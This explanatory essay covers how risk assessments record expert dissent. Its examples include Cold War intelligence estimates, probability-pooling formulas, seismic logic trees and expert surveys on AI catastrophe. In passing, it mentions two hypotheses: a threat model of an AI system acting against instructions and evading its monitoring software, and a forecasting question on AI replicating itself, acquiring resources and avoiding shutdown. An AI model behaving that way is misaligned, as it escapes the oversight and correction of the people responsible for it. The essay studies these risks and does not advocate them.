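# Recording dissent and unresolved expert disagreement in risk assessments

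## What it means to record a disagreement

A risk assessment gives a decision-maker experts' judgment of how a harm could happen and how likely it is. The experts often disagree, and sometimes they still do when the text is due. The writers can then look for wording that everyone will sign, combine the competing views into one number, or tell the reader who disagrees and why. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and safety regulators have rules, some decades old, for recording disagreement openly. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice when they publish risk assessments of their own systems.

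In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union or its allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow. The judgment appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies produced jointly for the president and senior officials. A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, deputy head of the CIA office that drafted the estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One said about 80 to 20 for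 an attack, another said 20 to 80, and the rest fell in between.

Kent wrote this thirteen years later, so the figures rest on his memory, and he did not say which member had given which odds. He wrote that he was shaken more by learning that Board members who had worked on the text together had failed to communicate with one another than by the reader's misunderstanding. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth in five months, and he wondered how much of the agreement in the others was real.

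Declassified papers show a similar split among the agency chiefs who approved the estimate. CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), a draft of 13 February, said only that an attack was a possibility that "cannot be overlooked". A week later, CIA's revised *NIE-29* (1951) called it a "serious possibility". The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *IAC Minutes 5 Mar 1951* (1951) shows that when the chiefs met on 5 March, they disagreed about how much Moscow cared about Yugoslavia and how it expected the United States to respond to force. One view was that the Soviets would not invade until they were ready for general war. At the other extreme, some thought the Kremlin might well attack that year because it expected that Washington would not fight an all-out war for a communist. The chiefs got past this disagreement by agreeing that they did not know whether Moscow had decided to attack, and that they believed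 an attack was a serious possibility.

Traces of the argument survive in the published conclusion, which CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from later that year, quotes at length. The competing views seem to reappear there as two judgments Stalin might make. The Kremlin "may estimate" that the West would not intervene effectively, or it may estimate that the West would give Yugoslavia large-scale support. A reader would have taken this for uncertainty that all the agencies shared. In May the agencies reviewed the estimate and repeated the phrase. CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) notes that every member of the Intelligence Advisory Committee concurred, and the committee's *IAC Minutes 3 May 1951* (1951) list Kent among those present at the meeting that approved the review.

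### Ways to handle a split

Vague wording shows that every participant could sign the sentence, but not what each would have written alone. Kent thought writers use it, knowingly or not, because it sounds definite while relieving them of responsibility. A vote shows how many people took each side, but it counts a member who puts the probability at 51 percent the same as one who puts it at 80. Averaging is a form of what statisticians call pooling, which combines several experts' probabilities into one number by a formula. It gives a planner one figure to calculate with, but the simple average of the Board's two extremes is 50 percent, which neither of those members believed. A range of 20 to 80 percent shows the size of the gap, but not whether the experts hold firm, opposed views or are each unsure across the whole span. A stated dissent gives the main judgment, the rival judgment and who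 holds it, so that readers can weigh them.

Writers of estimates also developed a practice that is easy to confuse with recording dissent. Keith Clark, who spent twenty years on the staff and Board, described it in a comment reproduced in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (Kent, 1994). From the mid-1960s, the drafters would sometimes give a judgment with their reasons, admit that it might prove wrong, and explore the less likely outcome. Clark thought this healthier than the rule of an earlier CIA director, Allen Dulles, that an estimate must give a single best answer to every question. It is good practice, but readers still can't tell whether any of the drafters thinks the judgment is wrong.

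Kent's own remedy was to standardize the vocabulary. With Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, he drew up a scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, each with a margin. On that scale the member at 80 percent would have had to argue for "probable" and the member at 20 for "probably not". They would have discovered their disagreement while they could still address it, although the scale offered no way to resolve it. Colleagues whom Kent nicknamed the "poets" objected that such definitions give language a false precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent agreed that many readers would miss it, which he deplored, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

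### Why experts differ, and which differences last

Experts may disagree because they use words differently, know different evidence, hold different models of how the harm would occur, or want different amounts of proof before anyone acts. If an assessment does not separate these causes, its readers will try to resolve the disagreement in the wrong way.

Differences over words are the easiest to remove, since one blunt question can expose them, as the State Department chairman's did. They are also common. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Loose wording can create a disagreement as well as hide one. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests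 on the Lex Fridman podcast, and paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. On AI's effect on human relationships, only 265 of 1,030 pairs were contradictory, and one person could consistently hold both conclusions in the rest.

The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a plausible example of experts disagreeing because they have seen different evidence. AI experts who were unfamiliar with AI safety research concepts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, which suggests that some of them had missed the arguments rather than rejected them. Causation could also run the other way, since people who think a risk is small have little reason to read about it.

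The chiefs of 1951 agreed that they lacked the intelligence to tell what the military build-up was for, but they filled the gap with different models of Soviet reasoning. Disputes over AI often follow the same pattern. Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers permanent control of superintelligent AI impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Across the whole debate on existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were over claims about causes, 26 percent over forecasts, 19 percent over present facts, and 11 percent over values. These percentages are based on language models'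 classification of what people said in interviews, and most of the speakers were not responding to one another.

Experts can agree on a probability and still disagree about how much proof a decision needs. Two engineers may agree that a valve will fail once in ten thousand uses, but one will not start the plant until someone shows that the true failure rate is lower, while the other will run it until someone shows that the rate is higher. More data on valves may not change either engineer's position.

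A theorem by Robert Aumann helps explain why only some of these differences survive discussion. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts, he proved that perfectly rational people must arrive at the same estimate if they start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and resulting estimates. Roughly, each person treats the others' estimates as evidence about what they have seen, and adjusts until the estimates match. When honest people's estimates still differ, this suggests that one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. Often, experts start with different beliefs about how the world works, so they interpret the same evidence differently. Secrecy can also keep data or frank estimates from some of the participants. The theorem does not address the difference between the two engineers, who already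 have the same number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.12 percent. According to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its position significantly after hearing the other out, and they disagreed partly over who bore the burden of proof. Scholars who run joint studies with an intellectual opponent seem to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that the answer was complicated, often because each side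 had learned where its own theory held. Those scholars could test the question they disagreed on, which nobody can do today for a catastrophe in 2090. Koçak and colleagues still expect forecasts to converge as evidence comes in and causal disputes to narrow with research, but they think disputes over values call for reframing or negotiation.

### Dissent, ownership and agreement for different reasons

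An unresolved disagreement is one that remains after experts have seen each other's evidence and arguments. It becomes a dissent only when a participant in the assessment says they do not accept one of its judgments. In this sense, an outside critic is not a dissenter, and neither was any chief who argued in March 1951 and then concurred in May. Recording a dissent means writing the disputed judgment and the dissenter's position in the assessment or its file.

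A dissent requires a main text that someone owns. The owner of an assessment is the person or body whose judgment the main text states and who answers for it. For the National Intelligence Estimates, this was the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA. Separating these two roles can produce odd results. Kent noted that in 1974 the Director's own deputy put forward a dissent, and the Director let it stand as an "Agency" footnote to his own finding. Attribution means saying who holds a position, whether by name, office, organisation or number of people. It lets a reader judge what the holder is in a position to know and might gain.

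Agreement for different reasons, where someone accepts a conclusion but rejects the argument given for it, is harder to spot. Suppose two of the chiefs had settled on 40 percent, one because he expected a general war that would begin in Yugoslavia, the other because he expected a local invasion that Washington would tolerate. If the United States had then publicly promised to defend Tito, the chief who expected a local invasion should have lowered his estimate at once, while the chief who expected a general war would have had much less reason to. Someone who saw only the shared 40 percent could not have known that the two estimates would diverge.

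### Threat models and risk reports

AI developers' assessments are exposed to this problem because of how they are built. In a risk report, a developer argues how large the risks from its models are and why. The argument usually rests on threat models, which are accounts of how a harm could come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, and with what capabilities. One threat model might follow an untrained person who wants to release a dangerous pathogen, from questioning a chatbot through laboratory work to the release. Another might follow an AI system that has access to a company's computers, acts against its instructions and evades the software that monitors it. Experts can dispute any step, and two experts who give the same probability for the whole sequence may expect different steps to fail. The developer owns the report and also has a commercial interest in its models. An outside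 body may assess the report, and that assessment is an external review whether or not anyone publishes it.

### The parts of a usable record

A reader who has to act on a disagreement needs six things. The 1951 papers are a fair test of these because the minutes record far more of the dispute than the conclusion given to policymakers does.

| Part | What it contains | Minutes of 5 March 1951 | Published conclusion |
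|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed judgment | The exact claim on which people differ | How probable an invasion is, and two beliefs behind that | The claim, with no sign of a dispute |
| Rival position | The dissenter's own answer, with odds if possible | Two opposed views, without odds | Similar views, recast as what the Kremlin may think |
| Holders | Names, offices or numbers | Missing | Missing |
| Reasons | The evidence or model behind the position | Moscow's stake in Yugoslavia; the US reaction it expected | The Western reaction Moscow might expect |
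| What would settle it | A finding or event that should move one side | In part: the chiefs lacked intelligence on the target of the build-up | Missing |
| Effect on the decision | What to do differently if the rival position is right | Missing | Missing |

Recording the disputed judgment takes more care than it seems. Koçak and colleagues separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which disappear once the root disagreement is resolved. In that analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy differ on seven points, four of which depend on whether capabilities will arrive gradually. A record that listed all seven without showing this dependence would obscure which one is most worth investigating.

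The last part is the easiest to leave out, since the experts may think it belongs to the policymaker. In 1951 the drafters could have included it. CIA's revised *NIE-29* of 20 February already included the judgment that Western weapons might enable Yugoslavia to hold off its neighbours, provided the weapons arrived well before an attack. An official deciding how fast to ship them had good reason to ask whether the odds of an attack were 20 percent or 80.

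## What averaging expert judgments loses

Pooling expert judgments gives a decision-maker one probability to weigh against the cost of a safeguard. Suppose six experts have shared their evidence about a possible harm and still disagree, with three putting its probability at 1 percent and three at 30 percent. The harm would cost 100 units and a safeguard that fully prevents it costs 10, so the safeguard is worth its cost if the probability is above 10 percent.

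### Two formulas, opposite advice

The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each expert's probability by a weight and adds up the results:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to one. If all six experts count equally, P is 15.5 percent, and the decision-maker should buy the safeguard.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p): the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then multiplies the experts' odds together, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, and turns the result back into a probability:

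O = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

P = O/(1 + O)

Three of the six experts put the probability at 1 percent, which means odds of 0.0101, and the other three put it at 30 percent, which means odds of 0.4286. With equal weights, the pooled odds O are the square root of the product of these two odds, 0.0658, which makes the pooled probability P about 6.2 percent. None of the experts believes that figure, yet at that probability the safeguard is a waste of money.

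Each formula has a good defence, but under different assumptions. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one camp has the right model and each camp is weighted by the probability that it is the right one. If the two camps were equally likely to be right, the probability of the harm would be 15.5 percent. When experts split a harm into accidents and attacks, the arithmetic means for the two parts also add up to the arithmetic mean for the whole, which is not always true of geometric means.

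Statisticians who prefer the geometric mean of odds point to how it handles new evidence. Suppose a test gives a result that is twice as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't, and all six experts accept this and double their odds. The geometric pool then rises to 11.6 percent, whether the analyst pools before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the six updated forecasts gives 24.1 percent, but doubling the odds on the old mean of 15.5 percent gives 26.8. These two figures match only if the analyst also shifts weight towards the camp that had thought the result more likely, giving it about 56 percent. The analyst can't make that correction from the average alone.

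The formulas also differ in how they treat very low estimates. If the three optimists had said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 15.5 to 15.0, but the geometric pool would have fallen from 6.2 to 0.65. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric pool zero. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding how far to trust experts who claim they can distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. A reader who sees only the pooled figure cannot check that judgment.

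### Why pooling often works

The best argument for averaging is that it forecasts well, partly for arithmetic reasons. Forecasters often score a prediction by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In any group, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If the harm does not happen, the six experts' average error is 0.045 and the error of their mean is 0.024. If it does happen, the figures are 0.735 and 0.714. In both cases the mean's error is lower by 0.021, the variance of the forecasts, so a decision-maker who doesn't know which expert to trust does better, on this measure, to average the experts than to pick one at random.

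The advantage of averaging grows over many questions. People err in different directions on different questions and few are on the right side every time, so the average is often more accurate than most individuals. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, where collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which are the ones risk assessors care about most.

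Averaging helps less when a panel is split into two camps. The three experts at 1 percent will have been closer than the average if the harm does not happen, and the three at 30 percent will have been closer if it does, so the average cannot beat more than half of the panel. Further questions also help less than usual, because people who share a model tend to be wrong together wherever that model applies.

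### What it is worth to know about the split

Suppose the decision-maker could pay for research that reveals which camp is right before choosing whether to buy the safeguard, and regards the two camps as equally likely to be right. The expected costs are:

| Policy | If 1 percent is right | If 30 percent is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 30 | 15.5 |
| Buy the safeguard now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
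| Research first, then decide | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

A decision-maker who acts on the pooled 15.5 percent buys the safeguard for 10. Doing the research first lowers the expected cost to 5.5, because the decision-maker skips the safeguard in the half of cases where it isn't worth buying. The research is therefore worth up to 4.5, nearly half the price of the safeguard.

Now suppose all six members of a panel say 15.5 percent. The average and the advice to buy are the same, but there are no rival estimates to choose between, so the panel's answers give no sign that research of this kind would save anything. Other research might. Someone who could foresee whether the harm would happen could cut the expected cost to 1.55 with either panel, but only the divided panel's answers suggest where to look. An official who receives only the 15.5 percent figure cannot tell which panel produced it.

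Someone who trusts the geometric pool also has a reason to want the research. The pool's estimate of 6.2 percent is consistent with these two camps only if the pessimists have about an 18 percent chance of being right. In that case, the decision-maker would skip the safeguard, at an expected cost of 6.2, and the research would be worth about 3.6.

The split has this value only because the 10 percent threshold lies between the camps. If the safeguard cost 0.5, even the experts at 1 percent would want it, and if it cost 40, even those at 30 percent would not. In either case the decision-maker could ignore the disagreement when making this decision. An assessor who doesn't know which decisions an assessment will inform can't rule out that one of them has a threshold between the camps.

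### Keith and Morgan against combining rival models

The calculation above assumed that each camp was equally likely to be right because each had three members. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, an essay on climate policy, Keith (1996) criticised this kind of inference, arguing that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. That share depends on whom the organisers invited, who accepted, and which school of thought trained more students. If the organisers of the six-person panel had invited four more optimists, the arithmetic mean would have fallen to 9.7 percent and the advice would have changed from buying the safeguard to not buying it, even though nobody had learned anything new about the harm.

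Keith's alternative was to carry each expert's judgment through the analysis separately and see whether the recommended policy differs from one expert to another. If it doesn't, the judgments don't need to be combined. If it does, the decision-maker should know that the choice depends on an unsettled scientific question.

Morgan, an engineer who had spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, took a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). Whether an average is useful depends on why the experts differ. If they share a model and disagree about one quantity in it, such as how often a valve sticks, an average can be a sensible summary. If they disagree about how the system works, the average may describe an outcome that none of them thinks possible. Suppose one group expects a system to degrade slowly and another expects it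 to hold steady and then collapse. The average is a moderately fast decline, and a planner who prepared for that would not be ready for either. Morgan also warned against treating expert interviews as a cheap replacement for research, and thought them justified only when the best available research would still leave too much unknown at the time of the decision.

A weakness of this position is that it leaves the hardest step to the decision-maker, who still has to decide how seriously to take each camp when setting a budget. In the example, the safeguard is worth its cost if the pessimists have more than a 31 percent chance of being right. An official who receives two separate analyses has to judge whether the chance is that high, probably with less knowledge of the subject than anyone on the panel.

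### Cooke's reply: weigh experts by testing them

The mathematician Roger Cooke agreed that the number of experts who hold a view is a poor basis for weighting it, and proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions. In his Classical Model, experts answer both the questions of interest and test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a range, such as one they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. The analyst then calculates two scores.

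The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated ranges were statistically accurate. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value only half the time gets a score close to zero. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well by giving vague answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted arithmetic mean.

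Cooke (2007) described the aim as treating expert judgments as scientific data in a formal decision process with transparent rules, and left it to science itself to bring experts to agreement. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the method was a key part of decision support during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat in the West Indies, and it has informed public health policy and civil aviation safety. They also describe work that used 33 professional studies carried out after 2006 to test how well the weighted combinations did on questions not used to set the weights.

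Evidence from forecasting software supports the idea that the choice of forecasters matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while a team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points below them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

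If the three pessimists received a combined weight of 25 percent based on their answers to test questions, the pooled probability would be 8.25 percent and the safeguard would not be worth its cost. Weighting experts by test performance is a more defensible basis for a decision than relying on who happened to be invited. But the method needs test questions that bear on what the experts disagree about. Analysts can draw such questions from a volcano that keeps erupting but not from a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts with opposed models of that catastrophe may do equally well on every question whose answer can be checked. The pooled probability is also still an average, so readers cannot tell how the experts were divided unless the analyst publishes the individual answers and weights.

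### Seismic hazard studies keep the models as branches

Engineers who design nuclear plants need a number for the earthquake hazard at a site, but geologists disagree about where the faults are, how large an earthquake they can produce and how strongly the ground would shake. In the 1980s, two large studies of the eastern United States reached very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then drew up guidelines for using experts in such studies. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of methods for consulting experts, lists the committee's report (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) as agency guidance for the nuclear field.

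Under the guidelines, scientists who favour a particular model present it and defend it against challenge. A separate group of evaluators must then represent the full range of technically defensible views, including models they would not choose themselves. The evaluators put the surviving models into a logic tree, which has one branch for each model at each disputed point. They weight each branch by how much credence they give its model. With two models of the faults and three of ground shaking, the tree has six complete paths. The analysts calculate the hazard along every path, and each path's weight is the product of its branches' weights.

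The weighted mean over all the paths is an arithmetic pool, and engineers often design to it. But the analysts also keep the separate results, so they can report how much these differ and which dispute causes most of the difference. When new data discredit a model, they can reduce its weight and recalculate without calling the experts back. The tree also keeps two paths separate when they lead to the same hazard through different faults, so it records agreement reached for different reasons.

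A tree for the six experts would have two branches, at 1 and 30 percent, with a mean of 15.5. The pessimists' model contributes 15 of those 15.5 points, so the result depends mostly on how credible that model is. The tree shows which models compete, but the evaluators choose the weights. Unlike a recorded dissent, it has no place for an expert to object to those weights.

### How far apart forecasters are on AI

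AI risk combines the difficulties that Keith, Morgan and Cooke argued about: rival models, no track record, and a need to decide anyway. The most careful measurements of the disagreement come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022 for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

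Although participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other. The researchers think this would be puzzling if participants had been sifting evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions that would not resolve soon enough to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply Cooke's method to AI risk, because test questions that resolve soon would do little to separate the two sides.

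The Institute's 22-person study of concerned participants and sceptics was a 2023 follow-up to find the reasons for the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that eight weeks of discussion moved the median forecast only from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants and from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public responded to AI after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, as each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant 31.

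Any pooled estimate for these groups would depend heavily on the formula. The arithmetic mean of the two final medians is about 10 percent, roughly six times the geometric mean of odds, which is about 1.7 percent. The medians also don't show the spread within the groups. Final forecasts among the concerned ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 candidate "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds, most due to resolve by 2030. The researchers scored the most promising ones by how much the answer should be expected to change a person's belief. This is close to the calculation in the six-expert example, with changes of belief in place of money. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and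 avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe about tenfold, to 1 percent. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is mathematical. People with coherent estimates cannot expect to change them much in a predictable direction, so someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance that it will later be 1 percent or higher. The two groups also differed in which evidence would be most informative to them. The concerned participants would learn most from whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds and whether major powers went to war, while the sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters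 changed their minds and from progress in lethal technologies. Some popular topics were nearly useless, such as whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030, which made no difference to the median member of either group. Research may therefore deliver much less than the full 4.5 of the worked example, because no available study will reveal outright which group is right.

Answers to the longer-term questions came closer to explaining the gap. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics at 90 percent and the concerned at 88. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would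 remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the sceptics. A pooled figure for 2100 would have hidden both this near-agreement and the dispute about timing.

Rosenberg and colleagues also traced part of the difference to broader outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. These are differences of model in Morgan's sense. But they may matter less for some decisions than they appear to from the numbers, because several sceptics regarded even a 1 percent risk as far too high. One said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying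 should prompt the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### Newer panels

More recent projects have recorded disagreement as well as averages. METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, partly to find where they disagreed most about what would follow if AI began to automate AI research. That November the Institute launched a larger panel of 339 experts, surveyed about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping the full spectrum of views among experts and the public. The spread of forecasts in such a panel can come from disagreement between experts or from each expert's own uncertainty. In the six-expert example, it comes entirely from disagreement. A pooled distribution merges disagreement with individual uncertainty, whereas the IPCC, for one, grades agreement separately from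 evidence.

A summary figure from the panel can also mislead readers about what the panellists were asked. After readers objected that panellists had been asked in one question to predict other people's later judgments rather than events, the Institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Differing definitions can also mislead readers who compare surveys. In May and June 2026 the panel's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The next month, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a survey whose respondents gave 20 percent for the next five years. But that survey counted an event with a million deaths, while the Institute's definition requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Some of the gap therefore comes from the different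 definitions, and nobody can say how much without asking both groups the same question.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Its dashboard, described in the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading models and gives a 6 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. A median limits the effect of one extreme forecast but also hides it, since the lowest forecast could fall to almost zero without changing the result. The Institute avoids this by showing the individual forecasts, which run from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. For the median to be 6 percent, the other two must each be at least 4.5 percent. Someone considering a safeguard that is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds 3 percent would find three forecasts above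 that threshold and one below it, and would know which model's reasoning to examine before spending the money.

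## Dissenting footnotes in US intelligence estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute can print four model forecasts side by side because they didn't have to be reconciled in one text. An intelligence estimate presents a single argument on behalf of several agencies, so it needs a place to record disagreements between them. In the United States, agency heads have traditionally used footnotes to reject judgments in the main text.

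### An estimate with one owner

During the Second World War, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote the main intelligence estimates, and the Chiefs refused to allow "split papers", which carried dissenting footnotes or rival texts in parallel columns. Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, thought the weakness of the resulting unanimous papers was one reason military and civilian leaders redesigned the system after the war. Another reason was the attack on Pearl Harbor. A congressional investigation found that agencies had held most of the information needed to warn of it, but nobody had put it together for the president. Congress wanted one person to be responsible for that job, which went to the Director of Central Intelligence.

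On 12 December 1947 the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, issued its first intelligence directive. It required the Director of Central Intelligence to produce national intelligence, and each paper to carry either the agencies' official concurrence or an agreed statement of "substantial dissent". Later versions dropped the word "agreed", so dissenters no longer needed anyone's approval for their wording.

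General Walter Bedell Smith, who became Director in October 1950, made clear at his first full meeting with the agency chiefs that they could not outvote him. His deputy had drafted a memorandum that made the estimates the chiefs' collective "responsibility". The CIA's general counsel objected that the responsibility was the Director's alone, and the word became "judgment". The chiefs could still argue with the Director, and he could not make them concur. Smith later told them he would be willing to publish an estimate from which all of them dissented, though he did not want to.

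The agencies' representatives at drafting meetings took a year or two to get used to the estimate being the Director's paper. When three of them shared a view that the Board of National Estimates rejected, they would argue that the majority view belonged in the text and the Board's view in a footnote. The Board refused each time because it was drafting the paper for the Director and had no legal power to let a majority decide what the Director thought.

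Kent considered the right to dissent a necessary counterpart to the Director's control over the text. He argued that the agencies would have produced platitudes if they had had to bargain until they all accepted every controversial estimate. They would have rebelled if the Director had forced his text on them, and the joint estimate would soon have ended. Footnotes let the Director keep a reasonably clear judgment and let readers compare it with the objections.

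The right to dissent gives drafters an alternative to vague wording, but they can still choose the vague wording. Kent admitted that drafters usually softened some of their sharper wording to satisfy agency representatives who nearly agreed with the text, and critics complained that the estimates contained only what every agency could accept. All the agencies concurred in the 1951 estimate that used the vague phrase "serious possibility".

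Because agencies could record dissent in a footnote, they also had less excuse for going around the estimate. At a briefing on Soviet military strength, a senior Air Force officer interrupted to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with one finding. Eisenhower asked whether a footnote recorded this. None did, and Allen Dulles, Smith's successor as Director, had to say he had not heard the objection before. The president told him to withdraw the paper and put it through the agencies again. Only the Air Force's intelligence chief supported the general's view, so it went into a footnote. Eisenhower then knew that the other agencies had considered the general's view and disagreed.

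### From objection to footnote

Most objections never reached print. The Board sent its draft to the agencies, whose specialists reviewed it and whose representatives then met the Board to go through it paragraph by paragraph. The best representatives brought a sheet for each passage they disliked, with the Board's words crossed out and their own written in. The Board and the representatives looked for wording that would satisfy everyone without becoming too vague, and often found it. Kent thought this process improved far more estimates than it harmed.

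If rewording failed, the Board member in the chair had to judge how much the point mattered, how tenaciously the representative held to it, and whether he would take it to his chief. The chair preferred to settle minor points. If a point affected the sense of the estimate, Kent thought the chair had a duty to isolate the difference and make the representative state it as a dissent. This was hard work because representatives saw a footnote as a last resort and would try one approach after another to get their views into the text.

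A representative who could not win an argument registered a provisional reservation, since only the chief could dissent on behalf of the agency. Before the final meeting, the chief could decide to dissent outright, shift his position slightly to join another agency's dissent, or try one last time to persuade the Director. Meanwhile, Kent's office sent the Director a memorandum on the disputes it had failed to resolve. The chiefs met in the Intelligence Advisory Committee, later the United States Intelligence Board, where they could see how many dissents were coming from a small sheaf of papers at each place. Any dissents that remained after the discussion went to the printer with the estimate.

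Sometimes a dissent came without warning. In April 1962 Roger Hilsman, head of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), heard President Kennedy make a remark about Laos, and thought it made a new estimate irrelevant and perhaps offensive. Hilsman asked the intelligence chiefs to withdraw the estimate and threatened to get a presidential order. General Carter, who was chairing the meeting, told him that he could dissent from the whole estimate but that the meeting would go on. Hilsman dissented from the whole estimate in almost a thousand words, and its cover named INR as the exception to the agencies' concurrence.

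The process took six to eight weeks for an ordinary estimate, and often six to eight months for the large ones on Soviet forces. Kent thought papers written in a crisis suffered, partly because nobody had time to turn a vague objection into a clear dissent.

Custom governed what the footnotes could contain. In the body of an estimate, a dissenter could write almost anything at almost any length, and one Director said that even the Lord's Prayer would be acceptable. One dissenter also wanted to print several hundred words in the conclusions at the front, so that readers who went no further would see them. His note might have been as long as the conclusions, so the chairman persuaded him to write a short version that referred readers to the full argument, and later dissenters followed that precedent. The chiefs also discouraged footnotes that questioned the sanity or morals of the majority.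 Dulles warned the author of one that he, Dulles, would have to write a footnote to the footnote, that the author would then want to answer it, and that they had better not start. Dissenters found they could still be quite unkind if they began with "It is the opinion of" and their title.

Dissenters were also not supposed to point out that one of their earlier dissents had become the accepted view. This was understandable, because the same people had to meet again the following week, but it kept readers from seeing the kind of track record that Cooke's method depends on.

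Until 1965 a footnote gave only the dissenter's title. That year Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, found dissents by the armed services, which were part of his own department, in an estimate on Soviet forces. He asked the Director, Admiral William Raborn, who the nameless dissenter was, and his tone was sharp enough that Raborn decided to print names as well. Printing names helps readers weigh a dissent, but it also makes it easier for an annoyed superior to identify the dissenter.

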